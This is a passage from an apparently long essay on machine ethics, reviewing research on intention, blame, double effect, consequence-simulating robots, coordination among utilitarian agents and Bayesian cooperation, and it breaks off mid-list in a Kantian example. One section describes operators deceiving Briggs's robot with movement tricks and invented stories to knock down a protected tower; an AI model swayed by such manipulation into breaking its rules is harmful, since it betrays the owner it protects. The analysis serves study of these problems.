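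A scan can show that a brain area is active during a judgment, but not that the judgment depends on it. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, therefore used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, before people made their judgments in one experiment and during the judgments in another. In both experiments, people relied less on what the agent believed, and in particular rated attempted harms as more permissible than when the pulses targeted a control site. This is better evidence that judging attempted harm draws on the ability to think about beliefs. There are few such studies, though. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* identifies three on accidental and attempted harm, and their results differ on which of the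 two the stimulation affects.

How much beliefs matter also depends on what people are asked. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) imagines two friends, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk from the same bar on a snowy day. Both skid. Hal hits a tree, while Peter kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal can expect a $250 fine and Peter faces between two and a half and 15 years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally wrongly, but few people would give them the same sentence.

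To measure the difference, Cushman wrote stories that separately varied whether the agent believed an act would do harm, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding in a sculpture class. She may or may not expect the heat to burn his hand, may or may not want it to, and may or may not burn him. Eight settings with eight combinations each made 64 stories. Volunteers on a website read eight of them and answered one type of question on a seven-point scale, with 160 people for each type. Cushman then worked out how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained:

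| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether anyone got hurt made almost no difference to how wrong the act seemed, but it mattered a fair amount for blame and punishment. Belief mattered more than desire for every question. Cushman finds this intuitive because it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisonous, even if you wish the guest no harm, but hoping a cake is poisonous, without believing at all that it is, does not make serving it wrong.

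Cushman's explanation is that people use two processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and consider the actor's mental state. Judgments of wrongness depend on the second process, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both. Cushman tested an odd prediction of this theory with a new version of a story in which Jenny tries to burn her partner, but he lets go of the hot metal in time. In the new version, he then picks up a different piece of hot metal and burns himself. Jenny does the same thing in both versions, yet people blamed her less when her partner burned himself than when nobody got burned. Presumably they identified the other piece of metal as the cause of the burn and looked no further, which reduced her blame. Ratings of wrongness fell only slightly.

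*Mental states*, a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), reports that children's judgments fit this account. Three-year-olds often blame accidents as much as deliberate harm. By four or five, children are less likely to call an accident naughty, but until about seven they still judge how much punishment is due largely by the outcome. The review also describes a rival explanation for the effect of outcomes on adults. People who see a serious injury tend to infer that somebody was careless, so part of the effect comes from a judgment about the agent's mind. Some of the effect remains after allowing for this, especially for punishment.

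These experiments are a limited guide for machines because Cushman's stories stated what Jenny believed and wanted. The percentages show how people use that information once they have it, but a robot in a kitchen would first have to work it out.

### Societies and laws that give intentions less weight

Most of the early evidence came from large industrial societies. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, asked 322 people in ten societies about the same stories. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. Characters in the stories hit somebody, stole a bag, poisoned a village well or broke a food taboo. Some did it on purpose or had a motive, while others did it by accident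 or had a reason not to.

Across all the societies, the odds of a rating one point harsher were about five times as high when the act was deliberate or motivated. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba, herders in southern Africa, or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. Intent multiplied the odds by 20 for theft, seven for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. The effect differed most between societies for theft. Many moral philosophers would have expected agreement there, since a person who picks up the wrong bag by mistake seems clearly excusable.

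Barrett and colleagues also tested possible excuses for hitting somebody. Virtually every society largely excused a man who was defending himself, or who hit somebody to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Having a history of mental illness, or hitting somebody to break up a play fight mistaken for a real one, was a good excuse in Los Angeles but not on Yasawa. The excuses that worked nearly everywhere rest on things an onlooker could mostly see, such as the attacker or the fire, while those that varied depend on the agent's state of mind.

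In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, a post on the Cognition and Culture site, the anthropologist Dan Sperber questioned whether phrases such as "bad person" and "on purpose" have close enough equivalents in ten societies for the ratings to be comparable. The Yasawans had judged every offence in the main set of stories with the same mildness, and Sperber suggested that they may have thought the proper way to answer was to point to the middle of the scale. He also objected that the theft took place between strangers, which is unrealistic on an island where nearly everybody knows everybody else. Barrett replied that some or all of the variation might come from how people understood the stories, but that comparable data were worth collecting even before anyone could explain them. Sperber's objection to the theft story is harder to dismiss than his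 suggestion about the scale. That suggestion doesn't fit all the evidence, because the same Yasawans rated a blow in self-defence more leniently than an unprovoked one.

Western law sometimes ignores intentions too. As Kupfer and colleagues explain, somebody who breaks a contract is generally liable whatever the reason, and many places hold dog owners responsible for a first bite they could not have foreseen. Such rules are common where an activity is dangerous, a state of mind would be hard to prove, or the penalty is small. The review argues that individuals make a similar trade-off, working out somebody's state of mind when accuracy is worth the effort and the social risks. For example, people busy with another task can still tell that a harm was accidental, but they judge it more harshly than usual.

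This evidence rules out one version of the claim that moral judgment requires mind-reading, namely that people everywhere consider intentions whenever they judge harmful acts. Barrett and colleagues themselves reject that version and defend a weaker one, that reasons for action play some role in every society. The evidence doesn't show that ignoring intentions is as good as considering them, because a survey of how people judge can't establish how they ought to judge. Rules that ignore intentions mostly settle who should bear a loss. A court could order the old man's neighbour to return his banknotes without finding out why she took them, but it would have to find out before convicting her of theft.

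In negligence cases, English courts hold a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one, so they consider what a competent driver would have foreseen rather than what the learner did foresee. This still requires a model of a mind, but it is the mind of a hypothetical competent driver rather than the learner's.

### Putting a number on blame

A machine could use either kind of model in a formula from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The paper's definitions require a *causal model*, *probabilities* and *utilities*. A causal model is a list of variables with equations for how they affect one another. In Grace's case, the equation could be that the co-worker dies if Grace adds the powder and the powder is poison. The probabilities measure how likely each possible state of affairs was before she acted,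 and the utilities measure how much she values each possible outcome.

Blameworthiness compares what somebody did, *a*, with something else they could have done, *a′*. Let δ be how much more likely *a* made the bad outcome:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *a′*))

The degree of blameworthiness relative to *a′* is then

δ × (N − max(c(*a′*) − c(*a*), 0)) / N

where c is what an action costs the agent in effort, danger or distress. N is a number larger than any of these costs, and the larger it is, the less a cost counts as an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the final score is the highest one. The cost term is there for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by dying himself. Bob's inaction made all the difference to whether Tom lived, but most people wouldn't blame him for it.

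Suppose that Grace can either use the powder or fetch sugar from another floor, which takes one unit of effort. If N is 10, that effort reduces her blameworthiness score by a tenth. Assume also that the poison always kills and the other sugar never does. If Grace is almost sure the powder is sugar and puts the chance of poison at 0.001, her score for a death is 0.0009. If she puts it at 0.95, her score is about 0.86. Now suppose that the jar had a hazard sign that she didn't bother to read. She honestly thinks the risk is tiny, but anybody who had read the sign would have put it at 0.6. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the user substitute the probability she should have had, as they would for a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings. Her score is then 0.54.

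None of these scores depends on what was in the jar. Grace gets 0.86 for both attempted murder and murder, which fits people's judgments of wrongness but not of punishment. To distinguish murder from attempted murder, the machine would also need to know whether she caused a death. Halpern had already worked on a definition of causation with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The 2018 paper treats causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility, but leaves open how to combine them.

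The formula has some awkward results. If a poisoner's victim was certain to die anyway because of someone else, the poisoner's blameworthiness for the death is zero, although he intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this is reasonable because nobody can be certain of that in real life. A similar problem arises in large groups, where each member can say that their own restraint would have changed nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also acknowledge that real people don't have a complete set of probabilities and utilities, and that people would disagree considerably about what a reasonable person's should be. Courts have the same difficulty with negligence, but anyone using the formula has to choose specific numbers.

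### Intention and the doctrine of double effect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention starts from the idea that a person intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the act made no difference to it. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis values Rufus's death at 100 and prison at −200, and he doesn't care about Sibella either way. If the bomb is certain to kill both of them and Louis puts his chance of prison at one in ten, planting it is worth 100 − 20 = 80 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0.

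If Rufus will die whatever Louis does, doing nothing is worth 100, which is better than 80, so Louis would leave the bomb at home. He therefore intended to kill Rufus. If instead Sibella will die whatever he does, doing nothing is still worth 0 and he would still plant the bomb, so her death was only a side effect.

The simple test fails if Louis wants them both dead and values each death at 50. If Rufus is going to die anyway, doing nothing is worth 50, and Louis still prefers the bomb at 80. The same is true if Sibella is going to die anyway, so the test implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by looking for the smallest *set* of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if they were going to happen anyway. If both deaths are going to happen anyway, Louis prefers doing nothing, which is worth 100, to the bomb at 80, so he intended both.

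The distinction between intended outcomes and side effects matters most for the *doctrine of double effect*. The doctrine holds that an act with a harmful effect can be permissible if the agent intends the good effect, does not intend the harm as an end or a means, and the good outweighs the harm. Philosophers often illustrate it with a runaway trolley heading for five people. In the side-track case, a bystander can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one man. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley will miss them only because hitting the man stops it. In both cases the bystander throws a switch knowing that one man will die and five will live. A machine that considered only actions, outcomes and foresight would have to treat the cases alike. But people find throwing the switch less permissible in the loop case, and the doctrine offers the reason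 that the bystander uses the man to stop the trolley.

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a program that draws this distinction. The program represents the bystander's choice as a diagram of decisions, events and values, and finds the best plan. It then deletes parts of the diagram and checks whether the best plan changes. If the man on the side track is deleted, the bystander still throws the switch, so the man's death was a side effect. On the loop, deleting the collision removes the only thing that stops the trolley, so throwing the switch becomes pointless. The bystander therefore intended to hit the man, though not to kill him.

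The program has to know what the bystander wants, but an observer usually doesn't know this. Somebody who throws the switch on an ordinary side track may want to save five people or to kill an enemy. The program therefore infers the bystander's desires from the action, as the maze models inferred goals, and starts from the assumption that few people want anybody dead.

To test this, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed 100 people 11 arrangements of an ordinary side track. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or the brother of Hank, the man at the switch. People said whether throwing the switch was permissible and whether Hank did it to kill or to save. In every arrangement they were more likely to think he meant to save. They most often thought he meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. A model that gave intention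 a weight of 0.8 and the number of lives a weight of 0.2 matched people's answers closely, with a correlation of 0.97.

That is a good fit, but it is weak evidence about double effect. On all 11 tracks, hitting the person on the side track did nothing to help the others, so the experiment never compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect. For the loop case, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings. Their experiment shows that people treat a bad trade as evidence of a bad motive. The care robot might use the same inference to suspect a neighbour who does the old man an oddly expensive favour.

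The verdict on the loop also depends on how the designer draws the diagram. If hitting the man and killing him are separate variables, the bystander intends only to hit him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if a single variable covers both, their definition implies that the bystander intends the man's death. They think the single variable is right if the bystander can't imagine hitting him without killing him. This dependence on a modelling choice is worrying, because a bomber could separate the variables in the same way to argue that he intended only to put his victims in the path of an explosion.

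Some philosophers reject double effect. T. M. Scanlon argues that whether an act is permissible rarely depends on the agent's intention, and that intention matters more for what the act reveals about the agent. If he is right, a machine could decide whether to throw a switch without examining anyone's intentions, and would need to examine them only to judge the person who threw it. The person's beliefs would still matter to that judgment, as they do for Grace.

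### Judging with more or less information

A machine will know more about some people's minds than others. In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) designed software agents that can judge one another with no, partial or full information about the other's mind. An agent works out what its situation is, what it wants and what it can do. It then uses moral rules to decide which actions are good or bad, and ethical principles ranked by preference to choose the right one. To judge another agent, it runs the same process on that agent's behaviour, replacing its own beliefs, rules and principles with the other agent's as far as it knows them.

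Under one principle in Cointe's slides, *Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management* (2016), an action is right if it is possible, desired and not immoral. Suppose the care robot uses this principle and a rule that taking money without the owner's agreement is immoral. It has to judge the neighbour who mixes up the days and takes money for groceries that the old man asked for last week.

With no information about her mind, the robot uses its own beliefs. It knows that he hasn't asked this week, so it concludes that she acted wrongly. If it learns that she believes he asked, it can apply the same rule to the situation as she saw it and conclude that she did nothing wrong. Now suppose it also learns that, after a quarrel about money last year, she resolved never to touch his wallet, even at his request, and that she ranks keeping that resolution above being helpful. By her own standards, she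 acted wrongly. The robot's verdict changes twice, although it learns nothing new about what she did.

Complete information doesn't necessarily produce the best moral judgment, though. A thief who sees nothing wrong with stealing would pass a test based entirely on his own rules. Such a test shows whether somebody lives up to their principles, which is useful if an investment program claims to follow a particular code. For most other purposes, it seems better to judge the neighbour by her beliefs and the robot's rules. In *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, which builds on the same process, each agent uses its judgments to form an image of how ethically the others behave. A mistake about one person's beliefs could therefore affect how the agent treats that person later.

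### Copying human mind-reading

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions describe people as if they calculated expected values. Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord, in "On How to Build a Moral Machine" (2013), prefer to start from how human minds actually work. Any machine that makes moral judgments needs a concept of a person, of free choice and of responsibility, but philosophers have never agreed on what these are, and Bello and Bringsjord don't expect them to. They also doubt that a machine could always do the right thing by a general theory and still explain itself in terms people would understand. They therefore propose to model the concepts ordinary people use and the mental abilities that produce them. Mind-reading is central among these abilities. As a first step, they extended an existing computer model of mind-reading to try to explain why people's intuitions about responsibility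 differ.

The best argument for this approach is that a robot stays among the people it judges and has to explain its judgements to them. If it reports the neighbour, she will want to know why, and she can dispute "you knew that the wallet was his" in a way that she can't dispute a blameworthiness score of 0.54.

But a faithful copy of human mind-reading would include its faults. In an experiment described by Kupfer and colleagues, people thought a speeding driver who caused an accident was more reckless if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, although he drove in the same way. In another study, strong supporters of an American political party gave less weight to a good excuse when the wrongdoer was from the other party. A designer would presumably want to leave these habits out. It is less clear what to do about the philosopher Joshua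 Knobe's finding that people call a side effect intentional when it harms the environment but not when it helps. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, neither side effect is intended if the agent would have acted the same way without it. Either people are making a mistake about intention, or the ordinary concept already includes a moral judgment. If it does, a machine couldn't first establish what somebody intended and then use that to decide whether they did wrong.

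## Choosing an action when others deceive, react or coordinate

A machine that has to act often can't wait until the facts are in, as it usually can when judging somebody else's conduct, so it relies on what people tell it, which may be false. The result of its act may also depend on what they do next.

### A robot that people lie to

In the soda-can example, Briggs deliberately makes the moral part of the problem trivial. The robot has one rule, which protects a red tower whose owner is away, and it applies that rule perfectly. If it does something wrong, the cause must be that it misunderstands the situation, not that its ethics are faulty.

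Briggs's earliest design, M1, fails even when nobody lies to it. It refuses an order to knock down the red tower of cans, but it obeys simple movement commands, so the operator lines it up with the tower and tells it to go straight. M1 drives into the cans because it wasn't given the inference that driving forward destroys whatever tower is in front. That inference is easy to add, but the programmer then needs another for a red tower hidden behind a different one, another for a tower that would topple onto the red one, and more as the robot learns to do more things. A robot that had all the inferences might spend its whole time checking them. This is a version of the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without going through every one. A malicious operator makes the problem worse because he will look for a consequence that the programmer forgot.

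Once the robot can detect the movement trick, the operator turns to the lies about a faulty sensor and a last-minute gift. The first lie works on a robot that assumes people say only what they have grounds to believe. Most dialogue systems of the time made this assumption, which is reasonable for booking a plane ticket. The second lie works even on a robot that tests its sensors, because no sensor can detect who owns a tower. The last design, which Briggs calls half "gullible idiot" and half "paranoid skeptic", shuts out both liars and honest users.

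The robot lacks the three facts about the operator's knowledge and wishes that separate malice from a mistake. These facts matter because different mistakes call for different responses. An operator who has never heard of the rule needs an explanation, and one who hasn't noticed the red tower needs a warning. The robot shouldn't stop listening to either of them. When the operator tells it to go straight, the robot could find out a good deal by replying that this would knock over the red tower. An honest operator would apologise.

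A liar can apologise too, of course, and then try something else. Briggs offers no full solution, but he points to research by Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac on doctors whose patients may be inventing symptoms to get painkillers. The doctor has to compare explanations such as ignorance and ill intent, and test them in conversation. The method of planning in reverse can do something similar with speech. Suppose that one operator in ten is a liar, and that this one mentions the gift only after a direct order and a story about a faulty sensor have both failed. Somebody who really had been given the tower would probably have said so at once. Say that an honest operator would leave it this late 5% of the time and a liar 50% of the time:

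P(lying | late story) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

The story is plausible in itself, but the timing shows that the operator is being dishonest. A robot can detect this only if it can work out what an honest person would have done instead.

The robot could also ring the owner, which would settle the matter without the robot having to model the operator's mind. Briggs mentions a proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin to let a human override a robot's ethical software after entering credentials, so that others could review the decision later. This might deter operators from lying, but it wouldn't help the robot recognise a lie.

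Briggs concludes more broadly that even a perfect module for moral judgment would go wrong if it received the wrong inputs, and that supplying the right ones means solving long-standing general problems of artificial intelligence. In 2012 he thought this was possible in principle but perhaps far off. Language models have since made the conversation much easier to build, but a system that understands a sentence about a gift still can't tell from the sentence alone whether there was one.

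### Simulating others before moving

Some experiments support Winfield's view that an ethical machine must model itself and others. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot what they call a consequence engine. Before the robot moves, the engine simulates each of the robot's possible next actions and predicts what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby.

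They explain it with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine scores each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot that looked after only itself would turn left or stand still. Under the ethical rule, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself only if the human is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it would turn right and bump into her before she reached the hole.

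In the real trials, another small robot stood in for the human, and the hole was a virtual square 60 centimetres across. The stand-in couldn't detect the hole and drove straight towards it, swerving only to avoid obstacles. Every half second, a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 moves the ethical robot could make. With one stand-in, the method worked in every run. The ethical robot left its own route, drove close enough to make the stand-in swerve away from the hole, and then went on to its goal.

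The team then added a second stand-in at the same distance from the hole. Winfield's blog post *On internal models part 2* (2014) reports that in 33 runs, the robot saved one stand-in 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times, although it clearly had time to save one. Videos of the failures showed the robot setting off towards one stand-in, detecting the danger to the other almost immediately, and losing so much time by turning that both reached the hole. When it succeeded, small differences in timing and position had usually led it to detect one danger first.

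The robot predicted the stand-ins' movements well enough but failed to predict its own. Each simulation assumed that it would carry out the move under test, but half a second later it chose again and might drop the rescue it had just begun. Winfield had deliberately left out any rule for choosing between the two stand-ins, partly because he thought ethicists should decide on the rule. A reader of the blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov's later fictional robots choose at random between equal evils and then stick to the choice. Sticking to a choice would probably have saved one stand-in in most of the failed runs.

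Winfield and colleagues suggest that the engine arguably gives the robot a very simple artificial theory of mind. That description is generous, because the simulator predicts where the stand-in will go from its position and heading, without attributing any belief or aim to it. The robot couldn't distinguish a person who hasn't seen the hole from a workman about to climb down into it, so it would block both.

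### When people know what the machine will do

The stand-ins swerved the same way every time because their programs never changed. But people learn how a machine behaves and adjust to it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) used game theory to work out how pedestrians would treat cars that avoid all risk of hitting them.

Millard-Ball starts with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he explains that pedestrians on most streets give way to cars even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or not looking. If an autonomous car is certain to stop whenever it has room to brake, pedestrians no longer have this reason to wait.

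Suppose, for illustration, that crossing at once is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting 0 and a collision −10,000, and let *q* be the probability that the car fails to stop. Crossing is then worth (1 − *q*) − 10,000*q*, so it is better than waiting only if *q* is below about one in 10,000. The pedestrian should therefore wait if one human driver in a thousand fails to stop, but cross at once if the car always stops.

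Suppose designers train a car on recordings of today's streets. It would learn that pedestrians nearly always wait, but this would become less true as such cars spread, because the cars remove the reason for waiting. The traffic engineer's counts fail in this case, since predicting the change requires knowing why people wait, including what they believe about the car.

The car doesn't have to predict how pedestrians will react, though. Its designers or the city's planners could work that out once and put up railings or change the signals. It is also unclear what the car should do with the prediction. It could keep pedestrians cautious by occasionally refusing to stop, but threatening people's lives to save a few minutes would be very hard to defend.

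Millard-Ball thinks the cars' strategic disadvantage could slow them down in cities and hamper their adoption, but could also help make neighbourhoods better for walking, according to UC Santa Cruz, where he was working. The prediction comes from a model, not observed behaviour, and assumes that people can tell which cars will stop. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that autonomous cars will arrive gradually, so for a time pedestrians may wait because they don't know whether a person or a computer is driving.

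### Promises among utilitarians

Pedestrians and cars get in each other's way because they have different goals. Agents who all want the same good result can also fail to coordinate. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem for *act-utilitarianism*, the theory that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences.

In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that perfectly rational act-utilitarians could not rely on one another to keep promises or even tell the truth. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* lays out the argument. Promising and truth-telling are valuable because they let people make fixed plans and pass on information. That value depends on people expecting others to keep promises and tell the truth. But a perfect act-utilitarian keeps a promise only when keeping it has the best consequences.

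Suppose two care robots promise to meet at an old man's flat at six to lift him out of the bath. The lift takes two, so a robot that turns up alone has wasted the journey. Each robot should go only if the other will be there, so each will go only if it expects the other to come. It can expect that only if it has some reason to think the other expects it to come. This reasoning is circular, and however long the robots continue it, the promise never gives either of them a reason to set off.

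In a 1972 reply, David Lewis objected that Hodgson tacitly limits the agents to reasoning from the facts given in the example, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. Act-utilitarianism doesn't forbid them to know more. If the robots have a record of turning up when they have promised to, each can expect the other to come, and going is the best act for both. Each robot then relies on knowledge about the other, so Lewis's reply supports the view that a moral machine needs such knowledge. The reply better explains how act-utilitarians can continue a practice of promising than how they could start one.

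The MIT handout adds that even a successful argument along Hodgson's lines might not show that act-utilitarianism is false, only that people would do better not to believe it or not to live by it all the time. That distinction matters to philosophers but is less reassuring to a designer, who has to decide which theory a machine will apply.

### Whiff and Poof

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, shows that the trouble remains when the example is fully specified and nobody makes a mistake. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. Neither can influence what the other does. The value of the result for the world as a whole is:

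| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

According to act-utilitarianism, Whiff and Poof both do the right thing if they both push, but also if neither does. If Poof isn't pushing, Whiff would only reduce the total from 6 to 0 by pushing, and the same goes for Poof. So everybody can follow the theory without error and still end up with 4 units less than they could have had. Regan thinks many familiar cases have this structure, including paying taxes and saving resources during a shortage.

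Most people think Whiff and Poof should obviously push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie said much the same about a similar example, arguing that rational and well-meaning agents who know this about each other will act as if they had planned it together. Regan agrees that they should push, but objects that this answer doesn't follow from act-utilitarianism, which tells each agent to do what is best given what the other does.

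A more careful suggestion is that Whiff, knowing nothing about Poof, should assume he is equally likely to push or not. Pushing is then worth 5 on average and not pushing 3, so if Poof reasons the same way, both push, but they coordinate only by luck. Regan changes one number, making the result worth 5 when only Whiff pushes. Whiff still pushes, since pushing is now worth 7.5 on average and not pushing 3. But for Poof, not pushing is now worth 5.5 on average and pushing 5, so he doesn't push. They end up with 5, which is worse than if neither had pushed.

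Appeals to symmetry do no better. In another of Regan's tables, the result is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so by symmetry both should push, which gives 3, but the best result requires only one of them to push. J. J. C. Smart suggested that each should choose at random, using whatever probability would be best if both used it. Here, that means pushing with a probability of 80%, which gives an average of 3.2. Two identical care robots with two people to rescue would face a similar difficulty, because the same reasoning would send both robots to the same person.

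An agreement doesn't remove the problem either. If Whiff and Poof agree to push, Whiff should keep the agreement if Poof keeps it and break it if Poof breaks it, so the theory again permits both outcomes. An agreement helps only if it changes what they expect of each other, and Regan doubts that act-utilitarians are entitled to assume it will.

A machine might try to treat Poof as the care robot treated the neighbour, by estimating the probability *p* that he will push. Pushing is worth 10*p* and not pushing is worth 6(1 − *p*), so the machine should push if *p* is above 0.375. But the neighbour had already made up her mind about the money. If Poof is making the same calculation about Whiff, *p* depends on his estimate of what Whiff will do, which in turn depends on *p*.

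Regan's own proposal, *co-operative utilitarianism*, has two steps. Each agent first identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best results. Each then does their part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone else behaves. If Poof is a cooperator, the best plan is for both to push. The post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* points out that if Poof isn't a cooperator and won't push, Whiff shouldn't push either. If Whiff instead followed a rule of doing whatever it would be best for everyone to do, he would push regardless and get 0.

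Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if the agents who follow it, however many they are, always produce the best results they can as a group, given what the rest do. He proves that no theory of the form "do the act which..." can be adaptable. His own theory avoids this problem by also telling agents how to decide, which includes finding out whether others are willing to cooperate. This gives the argument for modelling other minds some of its best support. Poof might leave his button alone because he doesn't care, or because he doubts that Whiff will push. A forecast of his behaviour would be the same in both cases, but seeing that Whiff was willing would lead him to push only in the second.

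The definition of a cooperator may also be circular, since Whiff counts as one only if he cooperates with whoever else is cooperating, and the same is true of Poof. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison had dismissed a similar idea as circular or self-contradictory. Regan argues over two difficult chapters and an appendix that his own idea is neither.

Regan admits that his definition of success counts the consequences of the acts that agents choose, but not those of the procedure they use to choose them. He thinks this omission damages his theory only slightly. Winfield's robot lost both stand-ins in 14 runs solely because of how it made its decisions, so a designer may take the omission more seriously than Regan did.

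### Working out who is cooperating

Regan says relatively little about how to recognise a cooperator in practice. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a simulated player that does it by inference. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its own payoff, plus each other player's payoff multiplied by its degree of belief that this player is a Bayesian Reciprocator too:

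value = own payoff + Σ (other player's payoff × belief that the other is the same type)

The Bayesian Reciprocator competes with Selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and Altruistic players, who value everyone's equally. No player can see another's type. The Reciprocator starts with a probability of 0.5 that a new partner is also a Reciprocator, divides the rest among the other types, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes the partner's actions.

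Bob and Alice are two Bayesian Reciprocators who take turns choosing whether to keep what they have or give up 1 so that the other gets 3. Giving is worthwhile if 3 times the giver's belief that the other is a reciprocator is more than 1, so at 0.5 they both intend to give. On the first turn, Bob keeps by accident. With the error rate of 0.025 that the researchers used in many of their simulations, Alice's belief that he is a reciprocator falls from 0.5 to about 0.02, so she keeps as well.

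Bob can now reason that Alice would have kept if she were selfish, but also if she were a reciprocator who had just seen him keep. His belief that she is a reciprocator rises to about 0.66, because she is evidently not an altruist, so he gives on his next turn. That brings Alice's belief about him back to 0.5, and she gives too. Two players using *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, would have continued refusing each other until another accident broke the pattern.

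Bob's inference works only if he models what Alice believes about him. Modelling what she thinks he thinks, and so on, soon takes a lot of computation, so the program assumes that players who have seen the same events know they have done so and draw the same conclusions.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the players in the Game Generator, which produces an endless supply of different decisions. In each decision, one player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit one of the others, or do nothing. The size of the loss, the size of the benefit and the number of options vary. Over many generations, players tended to copy the types with the highest payoffs. The Selfish type did best when each pair met only once or twice, but the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type when pairs met three or more times. With nine meetings, it outcompeted the Selfish type as long as fewer than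 about 30% of actions were mistakes.

The Bayesian Reciprocator could also cooperate with strangers. It again became the most common type when no pair met more than once, provided that players could watch one another and enough interactions were public. Cooperation was more fragile in this version. It withstood error rates above 20% in players' actions, but the Selfish type took over when players misperceived 7.5% or more of what they saw. Players who misperceive an event still assume that everyone else saw the same thing, so their beliefs diverge without their noticing.

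Strategies like tit-for-tat can't play in the Game Generator because they need somebody to label one action "cooperate" and the other "defect". The researchers therefore also ran the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In most of the settings they tried, the Bayesian Reciprocator beat the best-known fixed strategies. Cooperation among the fixed strategies broke down once errors exceeded 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator kept cooperating at two to three times that rate. The same Bayesian Reciprocator won both the simultaneous-move and alternating-move versions of the game, whereas no single fixed strategy was best in both.

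These results show that inferring other players' motives can work where fixed rules of behaviour fail. They don't solve Regan's problem, in which Whiff and Poof have to choose together, because only one player decides at a time in the Game Generator. The players' list of possible types also included every type in the competition, an advantage that people lack. The list didn't include a con artist who behaves exactly like a reciprocator until the stakes are high enough.

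The Bayesian Reciprocator is also a doubtful model of a *moral* agent. It chooses whose welfare to count, whereas Regan's cooperators count everybody's and are selective only about their partners. The researchers themselves call it a "parochial cooperator". Once it is sure that somebody is an unconditional altruist, its formula gives their welfare no weight, just as it does with the selfish. A care robot that worked this way would stop counting the old man's welfare once it decided that he wasn't a reciprocator.

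## Asking what would happen if everyone acted on the same reason

Whiff does badly if he acts on what would be best for everyone to do and Poof doesn't. Still, people often appeal to a similar idea when they ask, "What if everybody did that?" The question is strange because everybody usually won't. People who skip an election or take a flower from the park can truthfully reply that their doing so will make no difference. Kant's categorical imperative is the best-known attempt to turn the question into a test of right and wrong.

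### The false promise

One of Kant's examples is a person who borrows money by promising to repay it, with no intention of doing so. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, works through a version of it in a logic designed for machines. Karli wants money to travel and is thinking of making a false promise to her friend Jan. The test has three steps:

1. State the maxim: "I will falsely promise to repay Jan, in order to get money to travel."
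2. Imagine the maxim as a universal law: everyone who wants money to travel makes somebody a false promise.
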